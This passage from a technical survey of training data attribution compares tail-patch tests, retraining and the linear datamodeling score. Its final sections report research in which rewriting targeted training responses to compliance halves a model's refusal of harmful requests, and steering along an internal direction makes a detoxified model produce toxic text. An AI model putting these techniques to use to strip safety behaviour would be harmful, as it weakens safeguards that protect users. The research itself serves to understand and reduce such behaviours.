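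The subtraction is necessary because most neural networks are not trained to convergence, so further training changes their predictions whether or not it includes the example. Suppose the query's loss is 0.50 in the finished model, 0.46 after further training without the example and 0.43 after further training with it. The example's score is 0.46 − 0.43 = +0.03. Comparing 0.46 with 0.50 instead would wrongly suggest that leaving the example out improved the prediction.

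Averaging over $\xi$ removes accidents of data order, such as a few unhelpful batches coming last, but it can take many runs. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), the effects of removing single examples were visible only in averages over a very large number of retrained models.

In the limit of one small step, further training and the tail-patch agree, apart from scale. If the training loss is an average over $n$ examples, leaving one out of a full-data step changes the parameters by the learning rate times that example's gradient, divided by $n$. The effect on the query is proportional to the product of gradients that approximates a tail-patch. Over more steps, their results diverge because further training includes all the other examples, which can counteract or reinforce the change.

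Further training also measures an example's contribution during training if the loss has a single lowest point and training always reaches it. The starting point then makes no difference, so further training and retraining produce the same model. Wei and colleagues note that this holds for classical models such as logistic regression under mild conditions. It does not generally hold for neural networks.

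### How closely gradient methods match further training

Wei and colleagues compared eight gradient-based attribution methods with further training. They used small networks on four tabular datasets (concrete strength, building energy efficiency, credit risk and income), an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, and a BERT model trained on film-review sentences from SST-2. They left out training examples one at a time, 100 for each tabular dataset and 50 for each of the others, and averaged the results over 100 random seeds. The BERT experiment alone took about 1,000 GPU hours, so the gold standard requires far too much computing time for routine use, even with a small language model.

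The measure of agreement was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. On the tabular data, first-order methods, which use only products of gradients, matched further training well at first, but their agreement declined as the training continued, quickly on some datasets and slowly on others. Most influence-function methods were steadier, and a few improved over time, but none came as close as the first-order methods did at their best. DataInf, which is supposed to include curvature, gave almost the same scores as the plain gradient product and behaved like a first-order method.

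It is not surprising that the first-order methods do well at first, because further training with a small enough step measures the product of gradients. This confirms that the approximation works on these models, but it doesn't show whether the highest-scoring examples shaped the model during its original training. The steadier results for influence functions are more informative, since they suggest that curvature captures some of the other examples' response.

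Agreement was much lower on CIFAR-10 and SST-2. On SST-2, almost all of the 50 sentences had sensitivities close to zero, and the same two were the most influential for nearly every test review. They were "outnumber the hits by three-to-one", labelled negative, and "a fresh infusion", labelled positive. Wei and colleagues infer that these two were the most important for learning to classify sentiment. Another explanation is that the model had already fitted the other 48 after 19 passes through the data. Wei and colleagues describe the sentence about hits as difficult. If the model's loss was much higher on these two sentences than on the rest, their high scores would reflect what it had not yet learned.

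To test whether the further-training scores could identify mislabelled data, they flipped the labels of 20 per cent of the examples they were testing and used the scores to separate the flipped examples from the others. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the result was 0.995 for SST-2, 0.758 for credit risk and 0.627 for income. These results support using sensitivity to find bad labels. But an example whose label conflicts with the model's prediction has a large remaining error, so it would be likely to score highly whatever part it had played in training.

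The meaning of a score's sign also depends on how the effect of further training is subtracted. The main comparison subtracts the average of all the runs that left out an example, instead of the run on the full dataset, because using the full-dataset run gave noisy results on the income data and SST-2. The scores for each query therefore add up to zero. A negative score means that an example supported the prediction less than the average tested example did, so the example could still be a weak proponent.

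It is still an open question how much further training to use. Too little may produce an effect too small to measure, while too much may give a result that is no longer specific to the starting model, because runs diverge as training continues. Wei and colleagues suggest that the range over which gradient approximations hold could help determine the amount. That seems reasonable for defining a local measure, but it would be circular for judging the approximations, because they would be compared with the gold standard only where they were already known to match it.

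### Behaviour, intervention and training process

Two careful researchers can measure the influence of the same example and get different answers without either making a mistake. Li, Zhao and colleagues explain this by defining influence in three parts: the behaviour $B$ to measure, the intervention $P$ on the example, and the training process $T$ that turns the intervention into a new model. The influence of example $k$ on query $q$ is then

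$$I(q,k)=\mathbb{E}\left[B(q,\theta_k)-B(q,\theta)\right]$$

where $\theta$ is the finished model's parameters and $\theta_k$ is the parameters that the process produces after the intervention. The common measures differ in at least one part.

| Measure | Behaviour | Intervention | Training process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail-patch | Probability of the target text | Train on the example once more | One step from the finished model |
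| Further training | Usually the query's loss | Leave the example out | More training from the finished model |
| Influence function | Usually the query's loss | Give the example slightly more weight | Local re-optimisation |
| Leave-one-out retraining | Any | Leave the example out | Training from the start |

Li, Zhao and colleagues tested whether these choices matter when approximation error is zero or very small. They changed one part of the definition at a time, using their clothing classifier and a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and close to 0 when unrelated.

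| Part changed | Rankings compared | Clothing | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Query's loss; lead of the correct logit over its strongest rival | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Behaviour | Query's loss; correct logit alone | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Intervention | Removing the example; giving it 0.001 extra weight | 0.91 | −0.05 |
| Intervention | Removing the example; giving it 0.1 extra weight | 0.77 | 0.06 |
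| Training process | One step; five steps | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Training process | One step; re-optimisation | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The comparison between one step and re-optimisation matters most for fine-tuning tests. On the clothing pictures, the two processes agreed on the sign of an example's influence in only 52 per cent of cases, barely better than chance. Their top 5 per cent of examples overlapped by 38 per cent, compared with the 5 per cent expected by chance. So a one-step test may find some of the same extreme examples as re-optimisation, but it barely helps predict whether a typical example would be a proponent or an opponent after re-optimisation.

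The clothing classifier has a single best set of parameters, so the order of its training data doesn't affect the final model, and further training to convergence would give the same result as retraining. One step still gave an almost unrelated ranking, because the parameters were not then readjusted to fit the other examples. A tail-patch can therefore fail to predict the result of removing an example even when the model's training history is irrelevant. In a large language model, the researcher has to consider both the training history and the missing readjustment.

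The results for removal and extra weight on CIFAR-10 are harder to interpret. The signs disagreed for about 90 to 95 per cent of examples, far more than chance would produce. Re-optimising the network may have changed its predictions in the same direction whichever example the researchers removed or upweighted. Wei and colleagues subtract this kind of effect, whereas Li, Zhao and colleagues compare each new model with the original one. A shift that is the same for every example can reverse many signs but does not change the ranking, so it would not explain the near-zero rank correlations. Those may come from noise in the re-optimisation.

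The choice of behaviour also affects which faulty training examples can be found. Li, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model, on 5,000 science questions, each with an explanation and an answer. They gave 500 examples a wrong answer and another 500 an explanation from a different question. Measuring influence on the answer's logit, or on its lead over the alternatives, detected the wrong answers much better than measuring influence on the loss over the explanation. The answer measures scored 0.64 to 0.94 and the explanation loss scored 0.11 to 0.13, where random ordering would score about 0.10. The explanation loss was better at detecting wrong explanations. With a plain gradient product, it scored 0.60, compared with 0.24 for the answer's lead.

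A researcher running a fine-tuning test also has to choose which part of the model's response to measure. If the model gives a wrong answer, a researcher who records only the average loss over the whole response may miss the training examples responsible, because the answer is a small part of the text.

### Past contribution and future value

Sensitivity is much more relevant than past contribution to deciding what to train on next. Matlin and colleagues separate an example's historical contribution from its future value, which they define as how much a particular change to the data would change a chosen measure of performance. That value depends on the current checkpoint, the rest of the training mixture and the amount of training remaining. A text that contributed little in the past may become valuable once the model has learned its prerequisites. In the example of the two multiplied parameters,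 a text that trains only the product has no value while both parameters are zero, but becomes useful as soon as $a$ reaches 1.

A tail-patch measures only how useful one more training step on a given text alone would be. It can therefore be applied to texts from outside the training corpus. A low score is correct for a text the model has already fully fitted, because another step on it would achieve little.

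Even so, the immediate gain poorly predicts the gain that remains after a longer run, as Banaei and colleagues found with their inserted documents. A developer choosing data for thousands of further training steps would need to test it over roughly that many steps, mixed with the other data planned for the run.

Matlin and colleagues also warn that an estimate for one action does not justify another, because removing a document, changing its weight and replacing part of the mixture are different interventions. Theirs is a position paper without new experiments, but the results from Li, Zhao and colleagues support the argument. A developer might find that a tail-patch on a passage raises the probability of a correct answer, and decide to include the passage in the next training run. The test would be some evidence for that decision, but very little evidence that the model would have failed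 to learn the answer if the passage had been removed from the original corpus.

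## Agreement between fine-tuning tests and retraining

When a model is small enough to retrain, researchers can check whether fine-tuning tests and retraining lead to the same conclusions. Two groups have done this, and in both cases the attribution methods that did best on a tail-patch test also did best in retraining experiments. This agreement helps researchers choose between methods, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a particular passage contributed to a particular prediction.

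### Removing examples and retraining

In *LoRIF*, Li and colleagues averaged leave-one-out effects over many pairs of training runs of GPT2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They chose 50 of 1,024 training sequences at random. For each of 50 random seeds, they trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked one chosen sequence, which took 2,550 runs. Models with the same seed started from the same parameters and trained on the same batches in the same order, apart from the missing sequence. The effect of sequence $i$ on query $q$ is

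$$\frac{1}{50}\sum_{s=1}^{50}\left[L(q,\theta_{-i}^{(s)})-L(q,\theta^{(s)})\right]$$

where $\theta^{(s)}$ is the model trained on all the data with seed $s$ and $\theta_{-i}^{(s)}$ is the model trained without sequence $i$. A positive value marks a proponent. Pairing the runs cancels much of the randomness they share, and averaging reduces the rest. The average rank correlation with these effects was 0.40 for scores from the LoRIF method and 0.36 for LoGRA, an earlier method that also compares compressed gradients. Because the researchers chose the 50 sequences before computing any scores, the result covers ordinary examples as well as top-ranked ones.

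Removing many top-ranked examples at once has a larger effect. Li and colleagues ranked all 232,585 training sequences for each of ten queries, deleted some from the top or bottom of the ranking, and retrained the model with three seeds. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Deleting LoRIF's top 128 sequences raised the query's perplexity by 0.9, deleting the top quarter raised it by 13.1, and deleting the bottom quarter lowered it by 4.2.

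The fall in perplexity is more convincing than the rise. Deleting data also shortened the training, which would normally raise perplexity. This probably accounts for some of the rise, and there were no random deletions for comparison. The fall occurred despite the shorter training, so it is good evidence that the bottom-ranked sequences were opponents. Han and colleagues had found only weak evidence for opponents when they deleted them from BERT's training data.

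Removing training examples can also reverse a prediction. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) took 100 test examples that a classifier labelled correctly with all five random seeds. For each one, they deleted the training examples that an attribution method ranked as its strongest proponents, retrained with three seeds, and checked whether the classifier now got the test example wrong on average. They repeated this with larger and larger deletions, up to about 100 examples for a text task and 1,000 or more for some image tasks.

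The paper's own method, SOURCE, found sets of training examples whose removal reversed more predictions than the sets other methods found. SOURCE divides the training run into a few segments, estimates the average gradient and curvature in each, and calculates how much of an example's effect remains after the later segments. Its advantage was larger for models that had not converged or had trained on two datasets in turn. A tail-patch uses only the finished model, so it is also most likely to disagree with retraining in these cases.

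A reversal after removal shows that the model needed the deleted examples to get the answer right, which a reversal by fine-tuning cannot show.

### The linear datamodeling score

Most recent work compares attribution methods by their linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced with TRAK. To compute it, researchers retrain the model on random subsets of the training data, each usually containing half of the examples. They predict the output of each retrained model on a query by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in its subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the retrained models' outputs, averaged over many queries.

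Suppose a training set has four examples, A, B, C and D, with attribution scores of 4, 2, 1 and −2 for some query. There are six ways to choose half of them.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Log-probability after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 6 | 1 | −1.2 | 2 |
| A, C | 5 | 2 | −0.9 | 1 |
| B, C | 3 | 3 | −1.4 | 3 |
| A, D | 2 | 4 | −1.6 | 4 |
| B, D | 0 | 5 | −1.9 | 5 |
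| C, D | −1 | 6 | −2.3 | 6 |

For $n$ subsets whose ranks differ by $d$, the rank correlation is

$$1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times 2}{6\times 35}\approx 0.94$$

The method wrongly ranks the pair A and B first. A and B might be partly redundant, so that having both helps less than their scores suggest. No other set of individual scores could get every rank right, because ranking A and C above A and B requires C to have a higher score than B, while ranking B and D above C and D requires the opposite. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) makes the general point that individual scores do not retain all joint effects. A low LDS can therefore mean that the scores are bad or that the examples' effects are not additive.

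Evaluations typically use 100 subsets and retrain several times on each to average out randomness in training. For one experiment with GPT-2, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned 1,000 models.

Even that much retraining leaves some noise. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured how much it lowers the LDS. Let $\lambda$ be the variance in the output due to random seeds, divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. With $R$ retrainings per subset,

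$$\text{measured correlation}=\frac{\text{noise-free correlation}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

The median $\lambda$ across queries was 3.43 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.39 for GPT-2 trained on a small Wikipedia dataset. With the usual five retrainings per subset, perfect predictions would therefore score about 0.77 for the image classifier and 0.96 for GPT-2. Vary and colleagues derive the formula for ordinary correlation, but in their experiments rank correlation differed from it by at most about 0.02.

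This noise lowers every method's score by about the same proportion, so it should not change the ranking of methods much when there are many subsets and queries. It matters more when researchers quote an LDS as an absolute measure of a method's quality. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from as few as two retrainings per subset and correct for it, which reproduces the usual five-seed score with between a fifth and half of the retraining.

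### Tail-patch scores and the LDS on GPT2-small

An appendix to *LoRIF* plots the LDS against the tail-patch score. Each point is one attribution method with one choice of settings. To compute the LDS, Li and colleagues trained five GPT2-small models from scratch on each of 100 subsets, each containing half the data. The two scores rise together, and Li and colleagues call the linear alignment strong, but they give no correlation coefficient. Some points can come from the same method with different amounts of compression, so part of the pattern may show only that heavier compression makes a method worse on both measures.

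The exception is RepSim, which ranks training examples by how similar the model's internal states are for the example and the query. It lies furthest from the line. Li and colleagues suspect this is because RepSim does not use gradients and so does not find the examples that would change the parameters most in a tail-patch step. That would explain a low tail-patch score, but RepSim's LDS is also close to zero, so the lack of gradients does not fully explain why the two measures disagree.

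Another possible reason is that the LDS uses the scores of all the training examples, while a tail-patch uses only the top few. Similarity scores do not indicate which examples oppose a prediction, as Bae and colleagues note, so their sum over half a training set may be uninformative even if the most similar examples are useful.

RepSim is the only method in the comparison that does not use gradients, so the plot shows little about how well the two measures agree for methods without gradients. Such methods can predict retraining well. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) introduced AirRep, which learns text representations specifically for attribution. AirRep had the highest LDS on all four datasets tested, while earlier methods based on representations did poorly. The *LoRIF* comparison does not include AirRep, so it is unknown whether AirRep would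 also do well on a tail-patch.

After finding this agreement, Li and colleagues judged attribution quality on OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-70B using only the tail-patch score and another language model's ratings of how relevant the top results were. The table gives the best result for each method on GPT2-small and OLMo.

| Method | What it compares | LDS, GPT2-small | Tail-patch score, OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
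| EK-FAC | Full gradients, with curvature | 0.394 | – |
| LoRIF | Compressed gradients, with curvature | 0.343 | 0.99% |
| LoGRA | Compressed gradients, with curvature | 0.312 | 0.55% |
| TrackStar | Compressed gradients, with curvature and equal lengths | 0.262 | – |
| Plain gradient product | Compressed gradients | 0.058 | 0.41% |
| RepSim | Internal states | 0.010 | 0.14% |

The four methods with results in both columns rank in the same order in each. This is encouraging, but no retraining result shows whether the agreement holds for the two larger models. OLMo has 56 times as many parameters as GPT2-small, and Apertus has 565 times as many. The task is also different, because GPT2-small learned everything it knew from the sequences that the methods ranked, while for OLMo and Apertus the methods ranked only the examples from a later fine-tuning stage, after pretraining had taught the models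 most of what they knew.

### Retraining in the DABGO study

Berdoz and colleagues checked their absolute version of the tail-patch score by retraining a small GPT-2-style model on literary texts from Project Gutenberg. They had the model generate four passages and used four attribution methods to pick the most influential training examples for each one. They then deleted the top 20, 50 or 100 examples, at most 0.6 per cent of the training set, and retrained the model from scratch each time.

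Berdoz and colleagues found that deleting the examples chosen by their own method, DABGO, raised the loss on the generated passages more than deleting those chosen by BM25, Gecko or TrackStar. DABGO also had the highest tail-patch score for the top 20 examples, at 471 per cent, compared with 259 for Gecko, 104 for BM25 and 61 for TrackStar. They take this agreement as support for the tail-patch score.

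The experiment shows the direction of the effect, which an absolute score cannot. The loss rose after the deletions, so DABGO's choices must on balance have supported the passages. But the experiment is weak support for the tail-patch score. Berdoz and colleagues report that the same method came first on both measures, which would happen by chance a quarter of the time with four methods. They do not claim that the other three came in the same order. They also describe only one new model for each deletion, so differences between random seeds could account for some of the gaps.

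### Agreement about methods and about examples

A comparison of methods averages over many examples and queries. Two tests can agree on these averages and still disagree about most individual examples.

The *LoRIF* results suggest that the effects of single training steps can be poor predictors of retraining. To first order, the plain gradient product is the effect of one training step on an example, so its LDS roughly indicates how well the one-step effects of all the examples would predict retraining. That LDS was only 0.058. LoGRA scored 0.312 with gradients compressed to the same size, so compression alone probably does not explain the low score. The main difference is that LoGRA also accounts for curvature.

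The plain product omits the higher-order terms and the optimiser's rescaling, so real tail-patches might predict retraining somewhat better. Even so, a researcher who knew every example's one-step effect would probably still know little about the effect of retraining without a typical one.

The two findings are compatible if the tests agree mainly about extreme examples. One-step and re-optimised rankings agreed in this way for the clothing classifier that Li, Zhao and colleagues studied. A good attribution method could then score well on both tests by finding many of the examples that matter on both.

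Li and colleagues could have used their leave-one-out experiment to check directly whether a passage's tail-patch score is a good estimate of its leave-one-out effect. They had 50 models trained on all the data and the measured effects of removing 50 sequences. One tail-patch per sequence on each model would have taken 2,500 steps, far less computation than 2,550 training runs, but they do not report this comparison. Until someone does, the evidence supports using tail-patch scores to choose between similar attribution methods, but not to estimate the leave-one-out effect of a single passage.

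### TrackStar's two results

Chang and colleagues, who developed TrackStar, found that it had the highest tail-patch score in their experiments. Berdoz and colleagues found that it did little better than random selection on Wikipedia text, but their test differed from the first in almost every way.

| | Chang and colleagues | Berdoz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 8 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens of web text | GPT-2-style, trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts |
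| Queries | 5,415 factual prompts with short correct answers | 25 passages that the model generated from a subject's name |
| Training step | One passage at a time | The top *k* passages together |
| Change recorded | Signed, in percentage points | Absolute, relative to the starting likelihood |
| Version of TrackStar | With a correction for features common to the task's prompts | Without that correction |

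The missing correction is unlikely to be the main cause. When Chang and colleagues left it out of their own Wikipedia test, the score fell only from 0.90 to 0.87 percentage points. They also left it out for open-ended text.

The queries and the metric probably matter more. A small model often repeats phrases from its training text. Given "Ancient Rome.", the model wrote a sentence containing "centered on the city of Rome", and the passage that DABGO ranked first contains the same words. Training on a passage that shares a phrase with the query can greatly change the likelihood of the whole sentence, so this test favours methods that find matching wording. The passage that BM25 ranked first changed the likelihood by 159 per cent on average, compared with 3.9 per cent for TrackStar's and 1.6 per cent for a random passage. In the test by Chang and colleagues, the target was often a single name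 such as "USA", and passages with quite different wording could make it more probable.

The metric cannot explain everything, because TrackStar's choices also look poor to a reader. Its top passage for the sentence about Rome was a list of rulers in the British Isles. Small implementation details can make a gradient method perform no better than chance. When Chang and colleagues ran TRAK on 19.6 million sentences, its tail-patch score was slightly negative. They attribute this largely to how TRAK computed the gradients and to its not dividing each gradient by its length. Implementation details may also have hurt TrackStar in the smaller study. Nobody has changed the model, queries, metric and implementation one at a time, so we can't tell from either result how TrackStar would rank in a new setting.

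### Training on the query instead

In the mirrored test, researchers train the model on the query instead of on training examples, then measure how the loss on each training example changes. Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* that the examples most affected by this training are also the ones that most affect the model's prediction on the query.

The formulas in common use give the same value when the training example and the query are swapped. This is true of the product of their gradients, and also of the influence function if both examples' losses are measured, because the Hessian is symmetric. One short round of training on the query is therefore enough to score every training example, and each score only requires computing the example's loss, which is faster than computing its gradient.

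Ko and colleagues retrained models to compare how much the query's loss changed when they removed training data with how much the training data's loss changed when they added the query. The two changes had a correlation of 0.97 for logistic regression on CIFAR-10, where they could measure the effect of removing single images without much noise. For a small convolutional network, single images had effects too small to measure, so they used 30 groups of images and gave each group a different share of wrong labels, from none to all. They report the correlation for this network as 0.89 in one place and 0.86 in another.

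The result for the network therefore measures how well the test tells badly labelled groups from well-labelled ones, which is much easier than ranking ordinary examples. The correlation fell to 0.75 when 20 per cent of all labels were wrong instead of 50 per cent.

In practice, Ko and colleagues take a few steps from the finished model instead of retraining with the query added. They usually step in the direction that makes the query less probable, because a well-trained model's gradient on a familiar input is small. Using the same kind of mislabelled groups, they compared this with retraining on the enlarged dataset. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the two was 0.91 with 50 test images and 0.99 with 500. This is some of the most direct evidence that a few steps can match full retraining, but it covers only adding data to a small network, with large planted differences between the groups.

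### The charge of circularity

Gradient-based attribution methods estimate how training the finished model on an example would change its predictions, and a tail-patch test does that training. A high tail-patch score might therefore show only that the method predicts the test's result well.

One reply is that in the TrackStar study, the plain gradient product did far worse on web text than BM25, which uses no gradients. The gradient product is the most direct prediction of the effect of a single fine-tuning step, so it should have done better than BM25 if the test simply favoured methods that resemble it.

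This reply is only partly convincing. The plain product probably failed because its estimates of the one-step effect were noisy, and dividing each gradient by its length was enough to bring its score close to TrackStar's. The successful methods still compare gradients from the finished model, so their advantage may come from predicting the effect of a single step more accurately.

The plain product's tail-patch score on OLMo was three quarters of LoGRA's, but its LDS on GPT2-small was less than a fifth of LoGRA's. This comparison is only suggestive because the models and the amounts of compression differ, but we would expect this result if a tail-patch favours one-step predictors more than retraining does.

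This criticism applies even more directly to DABGO, which extends the mirrored test. DABGO trains one copy of the model towards the generated text and another away from it, then ranks training examples by the absolute difference in their loss between the two copies. Because of the symmetry that Ko and colleagues describe, this difference is close to what the absolute tail-patch score measures, although DABGO also adjusts its steps for how sensitive the model is to each parameter. Its high tail-patch scores are therefore unsurprising, and only the retraining experiment with four passages independently supports its ranking.

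BM25's results are a better reply to the objection, because BM25 can do well on a tail-patch without using the model at all. They show that the test measures more than how closely a method resembles it, but not that it compares different kinds of method fairly. Two methods that both use the finished model's gradients share most of the advantage of resembling the test, so a tail-patch is a reasonable way to choose between them. Only retraining can show that either one is better than keyword search or AirRep at finding the examples a model depended on.

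## Upweighting, deleting and rewriting selected examples

Developers often want to explain a behaviour that appears across many prompts, such as refusing dangerous requests or producing toxic text, rather than a single output. To trace such a behaviour, researchers can average the query gradient over a few hundred responses that display it and score the training examples against that average. The effect of acting on these scores depends on both which examples they select and what they do to them.

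### What an influence score predicts

Upweighting gives the selected examples more weight in the training loss, and deletion removes them from the data. Unlearning moves the model's parameters in the direction that raises the loss on those examples. Rewriting keeps each prompt but replaces the response.

An influence score predicts the effect of a very small change in an example's weight. Applying it to larger changes assumes that the effect stays proportional to the change. Let $I(x,y)$ be the score of prompt $x$ with response $y$ in a training set of $N$ examples. Changing the example's weight from 1 to $\alpha$ should then change the behaviour by

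$$\frac{(\alpha-1)\,I(x,y)}{N}$$

Rewriting removes one response and adds another, $\tilde y$, so its predicted effect is

$$\frac{I(x,\tilde y)-I(x,y)}{N}$$

The original example's score supplies only the second term. The new response has its own gradient and therefore its own score.

Suppose a developer wants a model to admit ignorance more often. One training prompt has a confident answer that scores −2. Replacing that answer with an admission of ignorance would raise the score to +5.

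| Intervention | Predicted effect, times $N$ |
|---|---|
| Double the weight ($\alpha=2$) | −2 |
| Delete the example ($\alpha=0$) | +2 |
| Train against it throughout a new run ($\alpha=-1$) | +4 |
| Rewrite the response | +7 |

Unlearning usually starts from the finished model rather than a new training run. Its first step is a tail-patch step with the sign reversed, so the plain gradient product predicts the step's effect better than the influence function does.

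### The same examples, reweighted and rewritten

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, upweighted, deleted and rewrote the same training examples. They studied abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They collected 300 questions, mostly with no known answer or a false premise, and paired each with a short abstention. They used EK-FAC to score 64,000 fine-tuning examples by their influence on the log-probability of these abstentions. They selected the 1,600 highest-scoring and 1,600 lowest-scoring examples, each 2.5 per cent of the data.

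For each set, they doubled the examples' weight, deleted the examples, or replaced the responses with either stock abstentions or stock statements of compliance, such as "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request." After each intervention, they retrained from the same base model with the data in the same order. As controls, they applied the same interventions to random sets of the same size. They did this for four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and measured the share of unanswerable test questions on which each model abstained.

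Doubling or deleting the selected examples had weak and inconsistent effects, which were not reliably stronger than those of doing the same to random examples. Some effects went in the wrong direction. For example, upweighting examples that supposedly opposed abstention sometimes made the model abstain more. Luo and colleagues also tried other weights and sets of 800 and 3,200 examples, but found no consistent pattern.

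Rewriting the same examples had much larger effects. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions the model abstained on after the researchers replaced responses with abstentions.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Highest-scoring rewritten | Lowest-scoring rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
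| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Replacing the responses with statements of compliance made the models abstain less, again by more than the same change to random examples did. In both directions, the effect generally grew with the number of examples rewritten.

The models also abstained more often when they should have answered. For OLMo2-7B, the share of abstentions that were appropriate fell from 77 to 68 per cent when the lowest-scoring examples were rewritten. But the models had not simply learned to abstain from everything, since the gains were largest on the two types of question in the query set. On questions that lacked necessary context, rewriting the selected examples often had less effect than rewriting random ones.

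Luo and colleagues found a similar contrast for refusing harmful requests, which they tested only on OLMo2-7B. The original model had a safety score of 84 per cent on HarmBench, a set of such requests. Replacing the responses in the highest-scoring examples with compliant ones lowered this to 42 per cent, while doing the same to random examples lowered it to 63 per cent. Doubling or deleting the highest-scoring examples left the score at 82 or 83 per cent. Rewriting their responses towards refusal raised it only to 86 per cent, and lowered the model's score on XSTest, which checks for unnecessary refusals, from 52 to 25 per cent.

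### Good places for new supervision

Luo and colleagues conclude that influence scores identify examples that can affect a behaviour, but that reweighting those examples fails to bring out the effect. The scores clearly carry some information, since on OLMo2-1B, examples chosen by influence had larger lasting effects than those chosen by TRAK, the plain gradient product, gradient length or the model's loss.

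An attribution is a claim about the original response, which rewriting replaces. In three of the four models, turning supposed opponents into abstentions helped more than doing the same to supposed proponents. The formula for rewriting predicts this, because the change is larger for an opponent. The formula also predicts that deleting opponents will help, but deletion, which tests the original responses alone, did not reliably support this.

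The selected prompts also tend to resemble the queries. One high-scoring example asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland. Luo and colleagues found a direction in the models' internal states that separates answerable from unanswerable questions, and prompts from both ends of the ranking lay further towards the unanswerable side than typical prompts. Unsurprisingly, new supervision on such prompts carries over to unanswerable test questions better than it does on random prompts.

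Resemblance explains the results only in part. When the researchers instead chose the prompts furthest in the unanswerable direction, rewriting towards compliance worked about as well, but rewriting towards abstention had much less effect, probably because many of those prompts already had abstentions. The influence ranking seems to select prompts that call for an abstention but don't already have one. A stricter control would use no gradients and pick prompts that resemble the queries but don't already have abstentions. None of the selectors compared did this.

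Luo and colleagues also used the ranking from OLMo2-1B to choose examples for the other three models, and it generally beat random selection. This result fits an explanation based on the prompts better than one based on a particular model's training history.

The rewriting result therefore supports using influence scores to decide where to put new supervision, but it doesn't support the claim that the original examples caused the behaviour. The same is true of results from relabelling proponents in classifiers. The weak results from doubling and deleting examples don't refute the claim, because the other 62,400 examples may teach the same behaviour, and the change in log-probability that the scores predict may be too small to alter how often a model abstains.

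### Deleting documents and penalising tokens

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, also found little benefit in deleting high-scoring examples. They trained Pythia-160M on a billion tokens of web text and used EK-FAC to score each document's influence on toxic completions. They then deleted the highest-scoring documents and retrained the model from scratch. Deleting up to 10 per cent of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10 per cent. Deleting half reduced it by 33 per cent but raised perplexity by 21 per cent.

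A long document may contain one toxic sentence among hundreds of harmless ones, and a single score for the document does not distinguish them. Because a document's loss is the sum of the losses on its tokens, its score can also be split by token. Coalson and colleagues scored each token and subtracted its influence on non-toxic completions, which cancels much of the contribution of common words and punctuation. They kept tokens in the top 1 per cent, prioritised documents with many of them, and included the neighbouring tokens, up to 2 per cent of the corpus. During training, they penalised the model for giving these tokens a high probability.

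This worked far better. The researchers generated 25 completions for each test prompt, and the share of prompts with at least one toxic completion fell from 56 to 5 per cent. Perplexity rose by only about 4 per cent.

Matlin and colleagues attribute the failure of document deletion to a mismatch in granularity. That is plausible, but the improved method switched from documents to tokens and also replaced deletion with a penalty. Deletion reduces a token's weight from 1 to 0, while the penalty reduces it from 1 to −1, so the influence formula predicts twice the effect even for the same tokens. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each change.

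The document scores probably had problems besides granularity. As a baseline, Coalson and colleagues used clean text to replace documents that a toxicity classifier had flagged. This reduced the average toxicity of the worst completion per prompt by 39 per cent, without hurting perplexity. They measured toxicity with the same classifier, which gave this baseline an advantage. Even so, replacing whole documents can help when they are well chosen.

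The penalty also produces a different model than deletion would. Coalson and colleagues found a direction in each model's internal states that distinguished toxic from non-toxic prompts. When they moved the penalised model's states backwards along this direction, the model produced toxic text for every test prompt. They infer that the model had at least partly learned to suppress toxicity, rather than simply failing to learn it.

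Fine-tuning a published 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with the penalty also sharply reduced its toxicity, even though the model had been trained on a different corpus. Training against a text can therefore reduce a behaviour that the model learned from other texts.

### A harmful behaviour in preference data

Deletion gives better evidence when a behaviour depends on a fairly distinct part of the data. OLMo 2 7B refuses to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After preference training, it usually complies if the request includes "no more than 50 words". Preference training teaches the model to favour the accepted response over the rejected one in pairs of responses to the same prompt.

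In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Xiao and Aranguri traced this behaviour to particular training pairs. For each of 150 prompts, they took the model's average internal state over a harmful response and subtracted its average over a refusal. They averaged these differences to get a direction for the behaviour. They then took the difference between the accepted and rejected responses in each of 378,000 training pairs, and ranked the pairs by how closely they matched the direction. In the top pairs, the accepted response typically complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

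They deleted the top 30,000 pairs, about 8 per cent of the data, and repeated the preference training from the same starting checkpoint. On 120 held-out prompts, the rate of harmful responses fell by 63 per cent. Deleting random pairs, or pairs chosen by a gradient method or a language-model judge, reduced the rate less, although the gradient method and the judge did better when the deletion was small. Nobody had planted the behaviour, so this is good evidence that the model learned much of it from the flagged pairs.

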